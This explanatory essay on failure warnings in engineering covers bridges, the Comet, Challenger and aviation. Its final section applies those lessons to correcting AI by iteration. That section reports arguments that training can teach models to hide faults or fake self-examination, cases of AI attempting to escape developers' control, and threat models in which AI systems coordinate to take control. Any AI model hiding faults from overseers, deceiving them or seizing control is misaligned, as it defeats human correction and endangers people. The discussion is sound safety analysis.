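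Cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables running to the towers, raise the same difficulty. In the early 1990s Petroski thought they were the type most likely to suffer the next dramatic failure. At China's Dongting Lake Bridge, for example, cables 10 inches thick swung from side to side by as much as 4 feet. Yet by 2004 no completed bridge of this type had failed catastrophically, and dampers had brought the vibrations within acceptable limits. Petroski still worried that this success was making engineers too confident that they could fix any new problem after it appeared.

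A warning can come before most failures and still usually be a false alarm. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 flexible bridges will fail in the next ten years if nobody does anything. Eight of those 10 will move visibly before they fail, but 99 of the 990 sound bridges will also move visibly.

| Invented example | Will fail | Will stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves visibly | 8 | 99 | 107 |
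| Stays quiet | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

In this example, 80% of failures come with a warning, but only 8 of the 107 moving bridges, or 7.5%, will fail. Someone who has heard only the first figure will wrongly expect nearly every moving bridge to collapse. But a moving bridge here is still about 33 times as likely to fail as a quiet one, so it would also be wrong to decide that motion is harmless after watching a few moving bridges stand for years.

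How to respond to a 7.5% risk depends on what the response costs. Suppose an investigation costs $1 million and a collapse costs $200 million. Investigating all 107 moving bridges would cost $107 million. If that led to repairs that saved all eight bridges that would otherwise collapse, it would avoid losses of $1.6 billion, minus the cost of the repairs. Replacing all 107 at $200 million each would cost $21.4 billion. A weak warning can therefore justify a closer look without justifying the most drastic response. Bridge inspection works in roughly this way. An executive at an inspection firm told NCC News, in *How Safe are Central New York's Bridges?* (2023), that perhaps a tenth of bridges carry some kind of safety flag, and that inspectors monitor some of them for a long time. He also knew inspectors who had closed bridges on the spot.

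False alarms also make people stop responding to warnings. A heap of coal waste that held back water at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, gave way in February 1972 and killed 125 people. Graham reports that people downstream hardly reacted to the warnings, which began only after the failure, because there had been at least four earlier false alarms. If people respond to only half of all warnings, a system that detects 80% of failures prompts action in only 40% of them.

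### How the record distorts the picture

Successful repairs make failures look less predictable than they are. If engineers in the invented example fix six of the eight moving bridges that would have failed, four bridges still collapse, two that moved and two that didn't. Anyone who studied only the collapses would conclude that half of failing bridges give a warning, when the true figure is 80%. As engineers get better at acting on warnings, a larger share of the remaining failures will be ones that gave no warning.

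Memory can have the opposite effect, because people tend to remember failures that someone filmed, such as Tacoma's. If people remember all eight structures that moved before failing but only one of the two that gave no warning, the remembered share with a warning rises from 80% to 89%. The two effects don't necessarily cancel out, and nobody has measured either one for bridges.

Engineers can also misidentify the cause of a failure. WSDOT notes that leading designers of the 1930s blamed earlier suspension bridge failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, not wind. If someone had carefully counted failures by cause at the time, the same mistake could have made wind look like a minor problem.

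The dam records are less likely to miss successful repairs, because they include accidents that people stopped. But they depend on owners reporting those accidents. According to ASDSO's *Dam Incident Database Search*, the association collects its records mostly from state programmes, only some of which have supplied historical incidents. A collapse is hard to hide from state officials, but they may never hear about a leak that the owner plugged.

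### Warnings that engineers design in

Engineers can often design a structure to give warning by choosing materials and proportions so that slow, visible damage comes before sudden damage.

Concrete is strong when squeezed but cracks easily when pulled, so builders put steel bars in the parts of a beam that will stretch. If an overloaded beam has a moderate amount of steel, the steel yields before the concrete crushes. The steel stretches a long way while still carrying its load, so the beam develops wide cracks and sags noticeably before it breaks. If the beam has too much steel, the concrete can crush before the steel has stretched much, and the beam fails with far less warning.

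The American Concrete Institute's building code, ACI 318, builds this difference into its safety factors. Designers calculate a member's nominal strength and then multiply it by a reduction factor:

- The factor is 0.90 for a member that gives good warning in bending. At the point where the concrete is about to crush, the outermost steel must already have stretched by about 0.5%, roughly two and a half times the stretch at which common reinforcing steel begins to yield.
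- It is 0.65 for a typical member in which the concrete would crush before the steel had yielded, as in many columns. This rises to 0.75 if a continuous steel spiral holds the concrete together.
- It is also 0.75 for shear, in which a beam breaks along a sloping crack and may do so abruptly.

A member with a factor of 0.90 needs a nominal strength of 111 units to carry a load of 100, and one with a factor of 0.65 needs 154. The member that would fail abruptly therefore needs about 38% more nominal strength. The difference is partly due to the lack of warning, but also because column strength is more sensitive to weak concrete and a failed column usually brings down more of a building than a failed beam.

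This is a sensible trade, since designers can accept a smaller margin if the structure is likely to show that something is wrong. But it helps only if the overload builds slowly enough for someone to see the cracks and the beam isn't hidden above a ceiling. It doesn't make a barge collision easier to predict.

Nuclear engineers ask for a more precise warning from some high-pressure pipes. They try to show that a crack would leak enough for operators to notice long before it grew large enough to break the pipe, which they call leak before break. The review plan of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for three margins:

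- The analysis starts with a crack that leaks ten times as fast as the smallest leak the plant can reliably detect.
- The crack that would break the pipe must be at least twice as long as this leaking crack.
- The leaking crack must remain stable under about 1.4 times the combined load of normal operation and a severe earthquake. The commission accepts a factor of 1 if the analysts add the loads in a more cautious way.

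If a plant can detect a leak of 1 gallon per minute, engineers calculate the length of a crack that would leak 10 gallons per minute. Suppose that length is 4 inches. The pipe passes the length test only if a crack shorter than 8 inches wouldn't break it. At the Silver Bridge, by contrast, a crack too small to see was large enough to break the bar.

A leak from an earth dam can be a much worse warning than a leak from a pipe for which engineers have chosen a tough metal, calculated how a crack behaves and installed instruments to find leaks. Water escaping from the dam can widen its own channel and cause a breach within hours.

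The commission does not accept the argument for pipes likely to suffer damage that the calculation cannot handle, such as certain kinds of corrosion or sudden pressure surges. Corrosion can produce a long, shallow crack around the inside of a pipe, which may weaken the whole circumference before any water leaks out. If a pipe qualifies, the owner can leave out some of the heavy restraints that would stop it from whipping around if it broke. Designers still had to size the emergency cooling for a complete break of the largest pipe.

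## From a warning seen to a fault corrected

A pipe designed to leak before it breaks protects people only if the operators act on the leak. People had evidence of trouble before the Quebec Bridge fell in 1907, before a second Comet airliner broke up in 1954, before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 and before a new footbridge fell in Miami in 2018. At Quebec, the engineers took too long to agree on what the evidence meant. The Comet's engineers repaired the wrong parts, and NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals as normal. Commercial airlines have since become much better at correcting the faults that accidents reveal, but under conditions that some other technologies lack.

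### Too slow: the Quebec Bridge, 1907

The Quebec Bridge was meant to cross the St Lawrence River with a clear span of 1,800 feet, the longest cantilever span yet attempted. Its lower chords, the long steel members along the bottom edge of each side, were in compression. When a compressed member bows slightly, its load acts off-centre and bows it further, so a growing bend is a sign that it may soon buckle.

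Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, worked in New York and relied on letters from Norman McLure, an inspector at the site. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) prints much of their correspondence. On 6 August 1907 McLure reported that two lower chords were bent where they met. For the next two weeks he and Cooper argued about the cause with John Deans, the chief engineer of the Phoenix Bridge Company, which was building the bridge:

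- Deans thought the workshop had bent the steel before delivery.
- Cooper suspected that a hanging beam had struck the chords while workers were putting them up.
- McLure was "reasonably sure" that the chords had bent under load, because he had looked for bends just before the crew put them in place and found none.

McLure's answer should have worried everyone most, but even he thought a stiffening plate would deal with the problem. Meanwhile the crew kept extending the span over the river, which increased the load on the chords. McLure also mentioned that his earlier inspections had left out the bottom chords of the anchor arm, the part of the bridge between the shore and the main pier. One of those chords, A9L, was the first to buckle.

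The bow in A9L grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*. Some workers were worried enough to stay at home. ENR's *Construction History* reports that a foreman halted work on 27 August and then changed his mind, and that McLure travelled to New York the next day to see Cooper. On 29 August Cooper ordered the work to stop, but the bridge fell that evening. The collapse killed 75 workers, and only 11 of those on the span survived, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*.

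The Royal Commission concluded that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, because bracing it or taking it down would have put too many lives at risk. The two days before the collapse were also too short for a repair. But the commission thought better judgement by those in charge might have saved the workers, who had more than enough time to walk off.

Cooper had received a different warning about 18 months earlier. In April 1904 the bridge's designer expected it to weigh about 62.7 million pounds, but the steel weighed about 74.1 million, 18% more. Cooper learned of the error from a February 1906 report. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7% to 10%, decided the bridge was still safe and let the work go on, partly because he saw no remedy. By then six panels of the anchor arm were standing. The commission found that a recalculation in early 1905, before any steel was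 up, would have exposed the mistake at once. It considered the error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been stronger.

The commission could not work out exactly who was in charge. Cooper approved the plans but avoided giving orders, and the bridge company had never hired a chief engineer with bridge experience. When the bow tripled, apparently nobody at the site had both the knowledge and the authority to clear the bridge.

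### The wrong cause: the Comet, 1954

The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), immediately suspended its Comet passenger flights.

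According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the body that set safety requirements then listed everything that might have destroyed the aircraft. The list included flutter, a failed window, fire and metal fatigue, in which repeated loading makes a crack grow. The committee thought fire the most likely cause. Engineers made many modifications to guard against these possibilities. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but recommended a return to normal service because "everything humanly possible" had been done.

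Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1954*. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* recounts that people had believed the modifications had fixed the unknown cause. Because they did not know the cause, they could not check whether the modifications had fixed it.

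The committee considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings. It trusted the cabin because of a 1953 test by the manufacturer, de Havilland. The company had pressurised the front section of a cabin about 18,000 times before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked enormous. But de Havilland had earlier tested the same section at up to twice the normal pressure. That had probably stretched the metal at the window corners in a way that slowed later cracking, making the test section tougher than the cabins in service.

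After the second loss, engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, immersed the cabin of a complete Comet in a tank of water. They pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight, until it split at the corner of a window. They used water because a cabin full of it splits relatively gently, while air would have made the failure as violent as a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence.

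| Cabin | Pressurised flights, or their equivalent in tests, before failure |
|---|---|
| Front section tested in 1953 | About 18,000 |
| Whole Comet in the water tank | 3,060, of which 1,230 were real flights |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The last three figures differ widely, but experience suggested that the lives of supposedly identical structures under such high stress could vary by a factor of nine or more. Wreckage from the Elba aircraft confirmed that its cabin had burst from fatigue. The laboratory had too little wreckage from the Naples aircraft to be certain, but thought the same explanation fitted.

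The officials who let the Comet fly again had grounded it, consulted widely and changed a great deal, but they acted before the best evidence came in. Naval salvage crews were still searching the seabed, and the front of the Elba cabin reached the laboratory on 15 April, a week after the Naples crash. Nobody in March had expected the crews to find so much, but the laboratory could have started preparing the tank test in January, because it did not need the wreckage. Arup kept the Millennium Bridge closed until it had reproduced the sway and measured its cause, which is a much better basis for a repair.

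### Accepted as normal: Challenger, 1986

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the steel segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. On several flights, hot gas damaged the rings without destroying the shuttle. On 28 January 1986, Challenger launched in unusually cold weather, a joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the loss found that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first did not recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then did not fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Early tests implied that the design had a serious flaw, but Thiokol rejected that conclusion. NASA overruled its own engineers, who considered the design unacceptable, and as the problems got worse, it played them down in briefings.

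The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger's last were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, and the damaged rings were better evidence about the joint. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. At 1 in 50, it would be about 62%.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA the normalization of deviance, the same process that had made the bounce at Tacoma seem normal. Once people had judged some damage tolerable and nothing terrible had followed, they compared the next, slightly worse damage with that new standard instead of the original design. In her account, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the engineers and managers gradually accepted more erosion of the rings without thinking they were gambling, because their analysis of the damage and the success of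 later missions had convinced them that flying was safe.

The commission put more weight on information that did not reach the right people. Thiokol's engineers had discussed the joints for years, especially how they behaved in cold weather, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. On the night before the launch, the company first advised against launching below 53°F, and then its management reversed that advice over its engineers' objections. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice, the objections, or the recent history of the rings. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. Nobody had invited a safety representative to that night's teleconference.

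Vaughan's explanation suggests that better reporting might not have been enough. Many of the people who knew the history of the rings had repeatedly concluded from it that the joint was safe enough, so sending the same history to more people might only have reassured them too. Her explanation seems stronger for the earlier flights, but the commission's seems stronger for the final night, when engineers objected and their objection stopped one level below the people who could have acted on it.

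### Cracks on the agenda: Miami, 2018

On the morning of 15 March 2018, the people responsible for a new footbridge at Florida International University met to discuss cracks in it. The bridge, a single concrete truss 174 feet long and weighing 950 tons, was already in place over an eight-lane road. The engineer of record, who was responsible for the design, assured the meeting that the cracks posed no safety risk. ENR's *Spreading Cracks on FIU Bridge Failed to Alarm Project Team* (2019) reports that the firm inspecting the bridge asked, "Do we need temporary shoring?"

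The span fell at about 1:46 that afternoon, while a crew was tightening steel rods inside the cracked member. The collapse killed six people, injured ten and crushed eight vehicles, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019), the full report from the United States National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), notes that two lanes under the north end were closed but the other six were open.

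The warning was visible, in the right place and early enough. Equipment World's *Cracks in Miami bridge were documented 19 days before deadly collapse* (2018) reports that someone had photographed cracks at the north end, where the bridge later failed. In a passage that the Miami Herald quotes, the NTSB found that everyone involved, including the university and the state's transportation department, knew about the cracks and that they were getting worse.

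The NTSB traced the collapse to mistakes by the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in calculating the strength of the failed connection and the load on it. Another company reviewed the design but missed the mistakes. Construction Business Owner (2019) adds two contributing causes: the engineer did not recognise what the cracks meant, and nobody obtained an independent review of the plan to repair them. FIGG had also been telling everyone else that the cracks were harmless.

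An independent engineer might have found the error if given a few days, but closing six lanes that morning required only that somebody take the cracks seriously. As at Quebec, the people in charge didn't act to protect lives, though they could have done so without first settling why the structure was failing.

### How a lucky escape changes judgement

Psychological experiments suggest why sensible people can be reassured by evidence that should alarm them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because people count near misses as successes.

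In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants read about past failures on a screen before making a decision. One group also read a final paragraph describing near misses. Since the groups otherwise had the same failure data, any difference between their decisions should come from that paragraph. They separate the risk people calculate from the risk people feel, and conclude that near misses make people feel safer. People may therefore accept the same statistics and still behave as if the danger were smaller.

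A success justifies some reassurance, but usually not much. Suppose an engineer thinks a rocket's chance of failing on each launch is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, an average of 12.5%. One success should lower that average only to about 11.9%.

A success with visible damage can be bad news. Suppose damage turns up after 10% of successes if the rocket is the safer kind and after 40% if it is the more dangerous kind. When a rocket succeeds but has damage, the probability that it is the dangerous kind is

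(0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 77%.

The engineer's estimate of the risk on the next launch should therefore rise from 12.5% to about 16.6%. Someone who records the launch only as a success will wrongly lower the estimate.

Near misses can make people more complacent or more cautious, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. After the same flight, engineers could report that a seal "held" or that hot gas burned partway through it, and the two descriptions can lead to different decisions.

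These experiments involved imagined dangers, so they can't show how much the effect contributed to the loss of Challenger, where engineers at NASA and Thiokol had spent years on a real one. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. The agency was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Other things may have changed along with the leaders' message, but the finding suggests that organisations can reduce the effect.

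### How airlines turned accidents into repairs

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of people making a dangerous technology safe by finding and correcting its faults. The head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), quoted in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026), said airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The fatal accident rate fell by more than a third in about a decade, even though flying was already very safe.

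The early Comet shows roughly how much safer flying has become. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by the Naples crash, or roughly 8,800 flights at the Elba aircraft's average of about 2.9 hours per pressurised flight. Counting only the Elba and Naples losses, about one flight in 4,400 ended in disaster, more than a thousand times the recent rate for fatal airline accidents of every kind. The comparison exaggerates the industry's progress, because the Comet is famous for failing and two losses give only a very rough rate, but the improvement is clearly huge.

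Progress is less smooth from year to year. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, a lower accident rate than in 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average. Eight of them were fatal, compared with an average of six. Such small numbers vary a lot by chance, so one year is weak evidence about the trend.

Investigations deserve only part of the credit. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* also credits regulation, training and new technology. It reports 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025 for the newest generation of airliners, about a third of the rate for the previous generation. Airbus sells the newer aircraft, so it has an interest in the comparison. But better aircraft are also one way lessons from old accidents protect passengers.

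One condition that made this possible was an investigator who did not answer to the manufacturer. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate civil aviation accidents, determine their probable causes and recommend changes. In Britain, the minister responsible for the Royal Aircraft Establishment told it in 1954 to use all its resources on the Comet. Speed also matters. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes IATA's concern that delays in accident investigations are holding back safety improvements.

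Investigators also need evidence. By the end of August 1954, the Royal Navy and others had recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft by weight. The minister told Parliament that the recovery and the laboratory's work had made it possible to find the cause (Hansard, 1955). Rules in most countries now require airlines to report serious incidents as well as accidents, so investigators can study many faults before anyone dies.

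Someone must also have the power to ground an aircraft and be willing to keep it grounded for long enough. In January 1954 BOAC suspended its own Comet flights, while the minister left the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness in force. He withdrew the certificate only after the crash near Naples, and this time the Comets stayed out of airline service while the laboratory looked for the cause. The grounding was costly, and BOAC had to reassign other aircraft and temporarily suspend its service to South America. But it had other aircraft, and no rival could force it to keep flying a type that had lost its certificate.

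The size of the failures matters too. The two Comet crashes killed 56 people but left the airline, the manufacturer, the laboratory and the government able to act. Because airliners come in fleets, what engineers learn from one applies to many others. Bridge engineers rarely have that advantage, since most large bridges are one of a kind. The Comets also stayed the same while the engineers studied them. The one in the tank had the same kind of windows as the ones that had crashed, so when it split that summer, what the engineers learned applied to every Comet still on the ground.

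## The case for correcting AI by iteration, and the objections to it

Supporters of iterative correction expect AI developers to work much as the Comet's investigators eventually did, learning from each generation of systems how to make the next one safer. Critics mostly agree that this works in ordinary engineering, but doubt that AI meets the conditions the method requires.

### Why OpenAI wants to release AI gradually

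OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the world should move gradually towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Moving gradually would let people experience the benefits and downsides, and write regulations, while the stakes were still relatively low.

Correcting AI by iteration assumes that AI improves gradually. In its 2025 safety statement, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were right, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities called for, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current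 one.

In its statement, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might study it in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release its outputs instead of the model itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work alone for long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's tests had not revealed the problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The example supports careful early use, but the first users were OpenAI's own staff, and internal use is a much more cautious step than a public release.

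Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history*, 2025).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also treats the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, and suggests that safety experiments could inform a decision on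 whether the whole field should slow down.

The weak step in OpenAI's reasoning is the inference that steady progress will produce usable lessons. In the London test, the crowd grew in small stages, yet the bridge behaved very differently beyond the critical number. An AI system's usefulness could also rise smoothly while some fault appears only past a certain level of capability. Small steps still help, because a developer who takes them is less likely to be far past the threshold when the fault first appears.

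### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, putting more weight on the organisations that adopt AI. They think these organisations won't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody let a similar system run something important.

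Adoption would therefore be slow, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a protection. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

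They also think the market often rewards caution. Waymo, which they describe as conservative, leads the self-driving companies on safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. However, they discuss only four companies, and they contrast these with social media firms. Harms from social media are much harder to trace to a product, and the market did less to prevent them.

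For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and carry on. They want stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure and strict limits on what each AI system can access. These defences would work against a faulty AI as well as a criminal, so they don't depend on anyone knowing what the AI is trying to do.

They exclude military AI from their argument, and they accept that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a broader objection, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows another gap in the argument. The unwanted behaviour began inside the developer, and customers' caution can't protect anyone from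 a system that causes trouble before they start using it.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun compares AI with jet engines. Nobody proved that jet engines would be safe before building one, and engineers made them extremely reliable through decades of testing and refinement. Commercial aviation's safety record supports his case for iteration. But people could learn from the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, because they had not been on board. The comparison holds only if every AI failure also leaves people who can learn from it.

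### Would anyone see the fault?

Real use reveals faults that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions relied partly on doctors having already identified the condition.

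John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, makes their faults harder to see. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they like more common. Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others, so it fails silently. AI training can hide faults without anyone intending it, because it reinforces whatever gets a good rating, including mistakes that people systematically overlook.

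The effect can be large even if training hides nothing new. In an invented example, a model has 100 faults, raters can recognise 80 of them, and training removes 90% of those 80. The raters now find only 8 faults, so they could easily think the model is 90% fixed. It has 28 faults left, including the 20 they can't recognise. The model is safer, but visible faults have become a much worse guide to the rest. Wentworth fears that training will also turn visible faults into hidden ones, which would be worse.

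He anticipates the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that such problems often come out only after a disaster, and that 20th-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone. This is a fair answer, but it makes his case depend heavily on how destructive AI can become.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) thinks heavy scrutiny might still find the faults. He imagines an AI roughly as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. It is mostly but not perfectly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Its developers can read its reasoning in ordinary language, specialists examine its internal workings, and other staff set traps to catch bad behaviour. Training rewards it for reporting its own faults. Harms still thinks trying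 to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether anyone can know that it would fail.

Harms estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability brings disaster, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility really means. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%.

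Harms describes the estimate as thinking out loud, and it changes a lot with its inputs. Halving the probability of each danger would raise the chance of success from 11% to about 43%. The dangers may not be independent, because a team careful enough to escape one is probably better at escaping the others. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance of success would be 30%. Harms also assumes an unusually careful project under a wise leader, so the 11% is not an estimate for the current AI industry.

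Wentworth answered in the comments under Harms's essay that training can reward a model for text that sounds like the result of searching itself for faults, but can't separately reward the search. Faking the text may be easier than doing the search. He notes that today's models, like people, often produce an answer first and then make up an explanation of how they reached it.

Harms compared the problem to finding out whether a student understands algebra. One correct answer might come from cheating, but harder questions, close supervision and essays would each add evidence. Wentworth replied that he would ignore this kind of indirect evidence because it mostly fails in practice, as people misunderstand how what they measure relates to what they care about. He argued that fields that do make progress have some other source of correction, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

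Much of their disagreement is about how often a badly aligned model would pass the same tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be well or badly aligned, and a well-aligned one passes 95% of the time. A pass raises the probability of good alignment from 50% to 83% if a badly aligned model passes 20% of the time, but only to 51% if a badly aligned model passes 90% of the time.

The bridges offer some support to each of them. Engineers learned very little about the danger from measuring the waves at Tacoma, as Wentworth would expect, but Arup learned enough from its measurements in London to repair the bridge. Researchers can examine some of what happens inside an AI model, which is closer to what Arup did, but their methods are still crude.

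### Would it point to the right failure?

People who want AI to be safer sometimes hope for a warning shot, a failure bad enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt one would teach the right lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a hostile superintelligence would leave people no chance to recover. A survivable disaster would therefore almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and people would probably blame it on something other than the approach of superintelligence.

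They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that it had been too stupid to notice, and that the remedy was a smarter AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to warnings, as they got used to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge bouncing. If a model tries a little harder than the last one to escape its developers' control, they don't think it will be news. They also don't expect the damage to grow in proportion to the danger, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

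Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Researchers still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, and Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance of that should have led to a ban on the riskiest virus research, but it didn't. This is one case with a disputed cause, and other cases went differently. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall to which automated trading probably contributed. Trading got new safeguards afterward, including automatic halts. They also note that fears about the safety of nuclear power led to a backlash that seriously held it back in many countries.

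The Flash Crash is a weak reply to the argument about superintelligence, though, because the trading halts guard against another failure of the same kind. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people will have to apply a warning from one kind of system to a very different one. Applying a warning was hard even at Tacoma, where the bounce and the twist occurred in the same bridge.

A misread warning can still lead to useful precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against biological weapons at the points where someone has to obtain materials and equipment. Those checks could stop either a terrorist or a misaligned AI, even if people had blamed the wrong one for the last attack. But they wouldn't help against an AI that had found an unguarded route.

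Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning shot, such as a disaster caused by a weak AI, might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments had already prepared for a ban. As a precedent, they observe that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then used the attacks as a reason, although Iraq had little to do with them. They recommend preparing now instead of waiting for a disaster.

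### Is the failure survivable?

The first critical try is the first time an AI system is in a position where its failure could not be undone. Yudkowsky used the phrase in *AGI Ruin* (2022) to explain why a problem with a simple solution could still be deadly. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile function called the sigmoid. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, works better. Yudkowsky thinks alignment may also have simple solutions that people would find with enough time and retries, but that they will face the first critical try with methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

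The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must succeed on that try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to a different one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal. He also warns that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go further. Unlike a bridge that keeps falling down, an AI with an unsolved alignment problem may work well enough to sell.

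In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having a single chance is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries about it.

People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no such conditions exist. That claim is separate from the claim that there will be a critical try, and it needs its own evidence.

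Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI could take control from humanity if it tried. He distinguishes four ways this might become possible.

| Who could take control | What would have to happen | How easy it is to prevent this situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and worth working towards |
| Several systems working together | They all choose to try and manage to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
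| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power before people can respond | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power and people fail to stop them one by one | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

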